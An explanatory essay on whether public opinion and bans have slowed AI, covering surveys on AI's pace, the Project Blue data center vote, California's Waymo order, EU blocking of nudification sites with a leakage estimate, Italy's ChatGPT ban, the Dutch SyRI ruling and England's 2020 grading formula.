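Most Americans say they want AI to develop more slowly, but the size of the majority depends on the question. In the September 2026 survey that Labow reported, 64% said AI was developing too fast. In spring 2025, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Some 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed.

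In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the unsafe development of powerful AI, about 64% of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever. That figure combines two different positions, since people who want proof of safety may support the technology later. Gallup's question has a different weakness. "Safety" and "security" are appealing words, and people who choose them in a survey might answer differently if the rules made their favorite product worse.

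None of these questions was about giving up AI that people already use. About three in five working-age Americans in Harvard's survey used generative AI, so many people must both use it and think it is developing too fast. These positions are compatible, because a person who stopped using ChatGPT would lose its help without noticeably slowing OpenAI down. Someone who wants a slower pace therefore has more reason to support a law than to stop using AI.

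Public opinion seems to have influenced decisions most where officials are close to voters and can refuse a project outright. In August 2025 hundreds of people attended meetings about Project Blue, a data center proposed near Tucson, Arizona, and the city council then voted unanimously against annexing the site. The developer kept pursuing the project on the same land under county rules, but the opposition led it to adopt a design that would use much less water.

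The evidence is weaker for other decisions. A video of a Waymo car trying to get past the highway patrol spread widely online, but California's regulator based its order on repeated entries into construction zones. It had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May and might have acted without the video. In national politics, majority support for slowing down has not yet led to a limit on training, and the recent proposals for pacing came from inside the companies.

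### Did any of these decisions reduce total AI use?

A ban reduces total use only by the amount that doesn't move elsewhere. Economists call the part that moves "leakage", a term they also use when a carbon tax drives factories abroad. If a ban covers an amount of use B and a share L of it moves, total use falls by

B × (1 − L).

The nudification sites that Mantzarlis studied had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including 6.3 million from the EU. If the EU blocked them all and nobody got around the block, worldwide visits would fall by about 17%. If a hypothetical 70% of the EU visits moved to new sites or continued through software that hides a user's location, the fall would be about 5%. Nobody has measured how many visits continue in these ways under this or any of the other bans.

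ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 100 million in November 2023 to more than 1.2 billion in December 2026, so these decisions did not stop AI's overall growth. They may have slowed it a little, but nobody knows how many people would use AI without them. Most were not meant to reduce overall AI use. Italy wanted ChatGPT to follow privacy law, and its ban largely achieved that, even though ChatGPT came back. California wants Waymo's cars to stay out of construction zones.

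Redirecting AI can matter as much as reducing it. A ban that moved image generators from making fake nudes to making advertisements would prevent harm, even though the amount of computing stayed the same. But the ban would do little for someone who fears that AI in general is becoming too powerful.

A few decisions have reversed a particular use of AI. In February 2020 a Dutch court struck down SyRI, a system that combined government data to identify people who might be committing welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life. The government did not appeal, and SyRI never returned, although in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a data-sharing law that critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

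England reversed course even faster in August 2020. The pandemic had forced schools to cancel exams, so the exam regulator used a statistical formula to adjust teachers' predicted grades, lowering about 39% of them. Students protested, and four days after the results came out the government abandoned the formula and let students keep their teachers' grades if these were higher. The formula was much simpler than modern AI, but its results were already determining who could go to which university. The government could drop it within days because teachers had already submitted a grade for every student. If schools had relied on the formula for ten years and teachers had stopped assessing students, there would have been no other grades to use.
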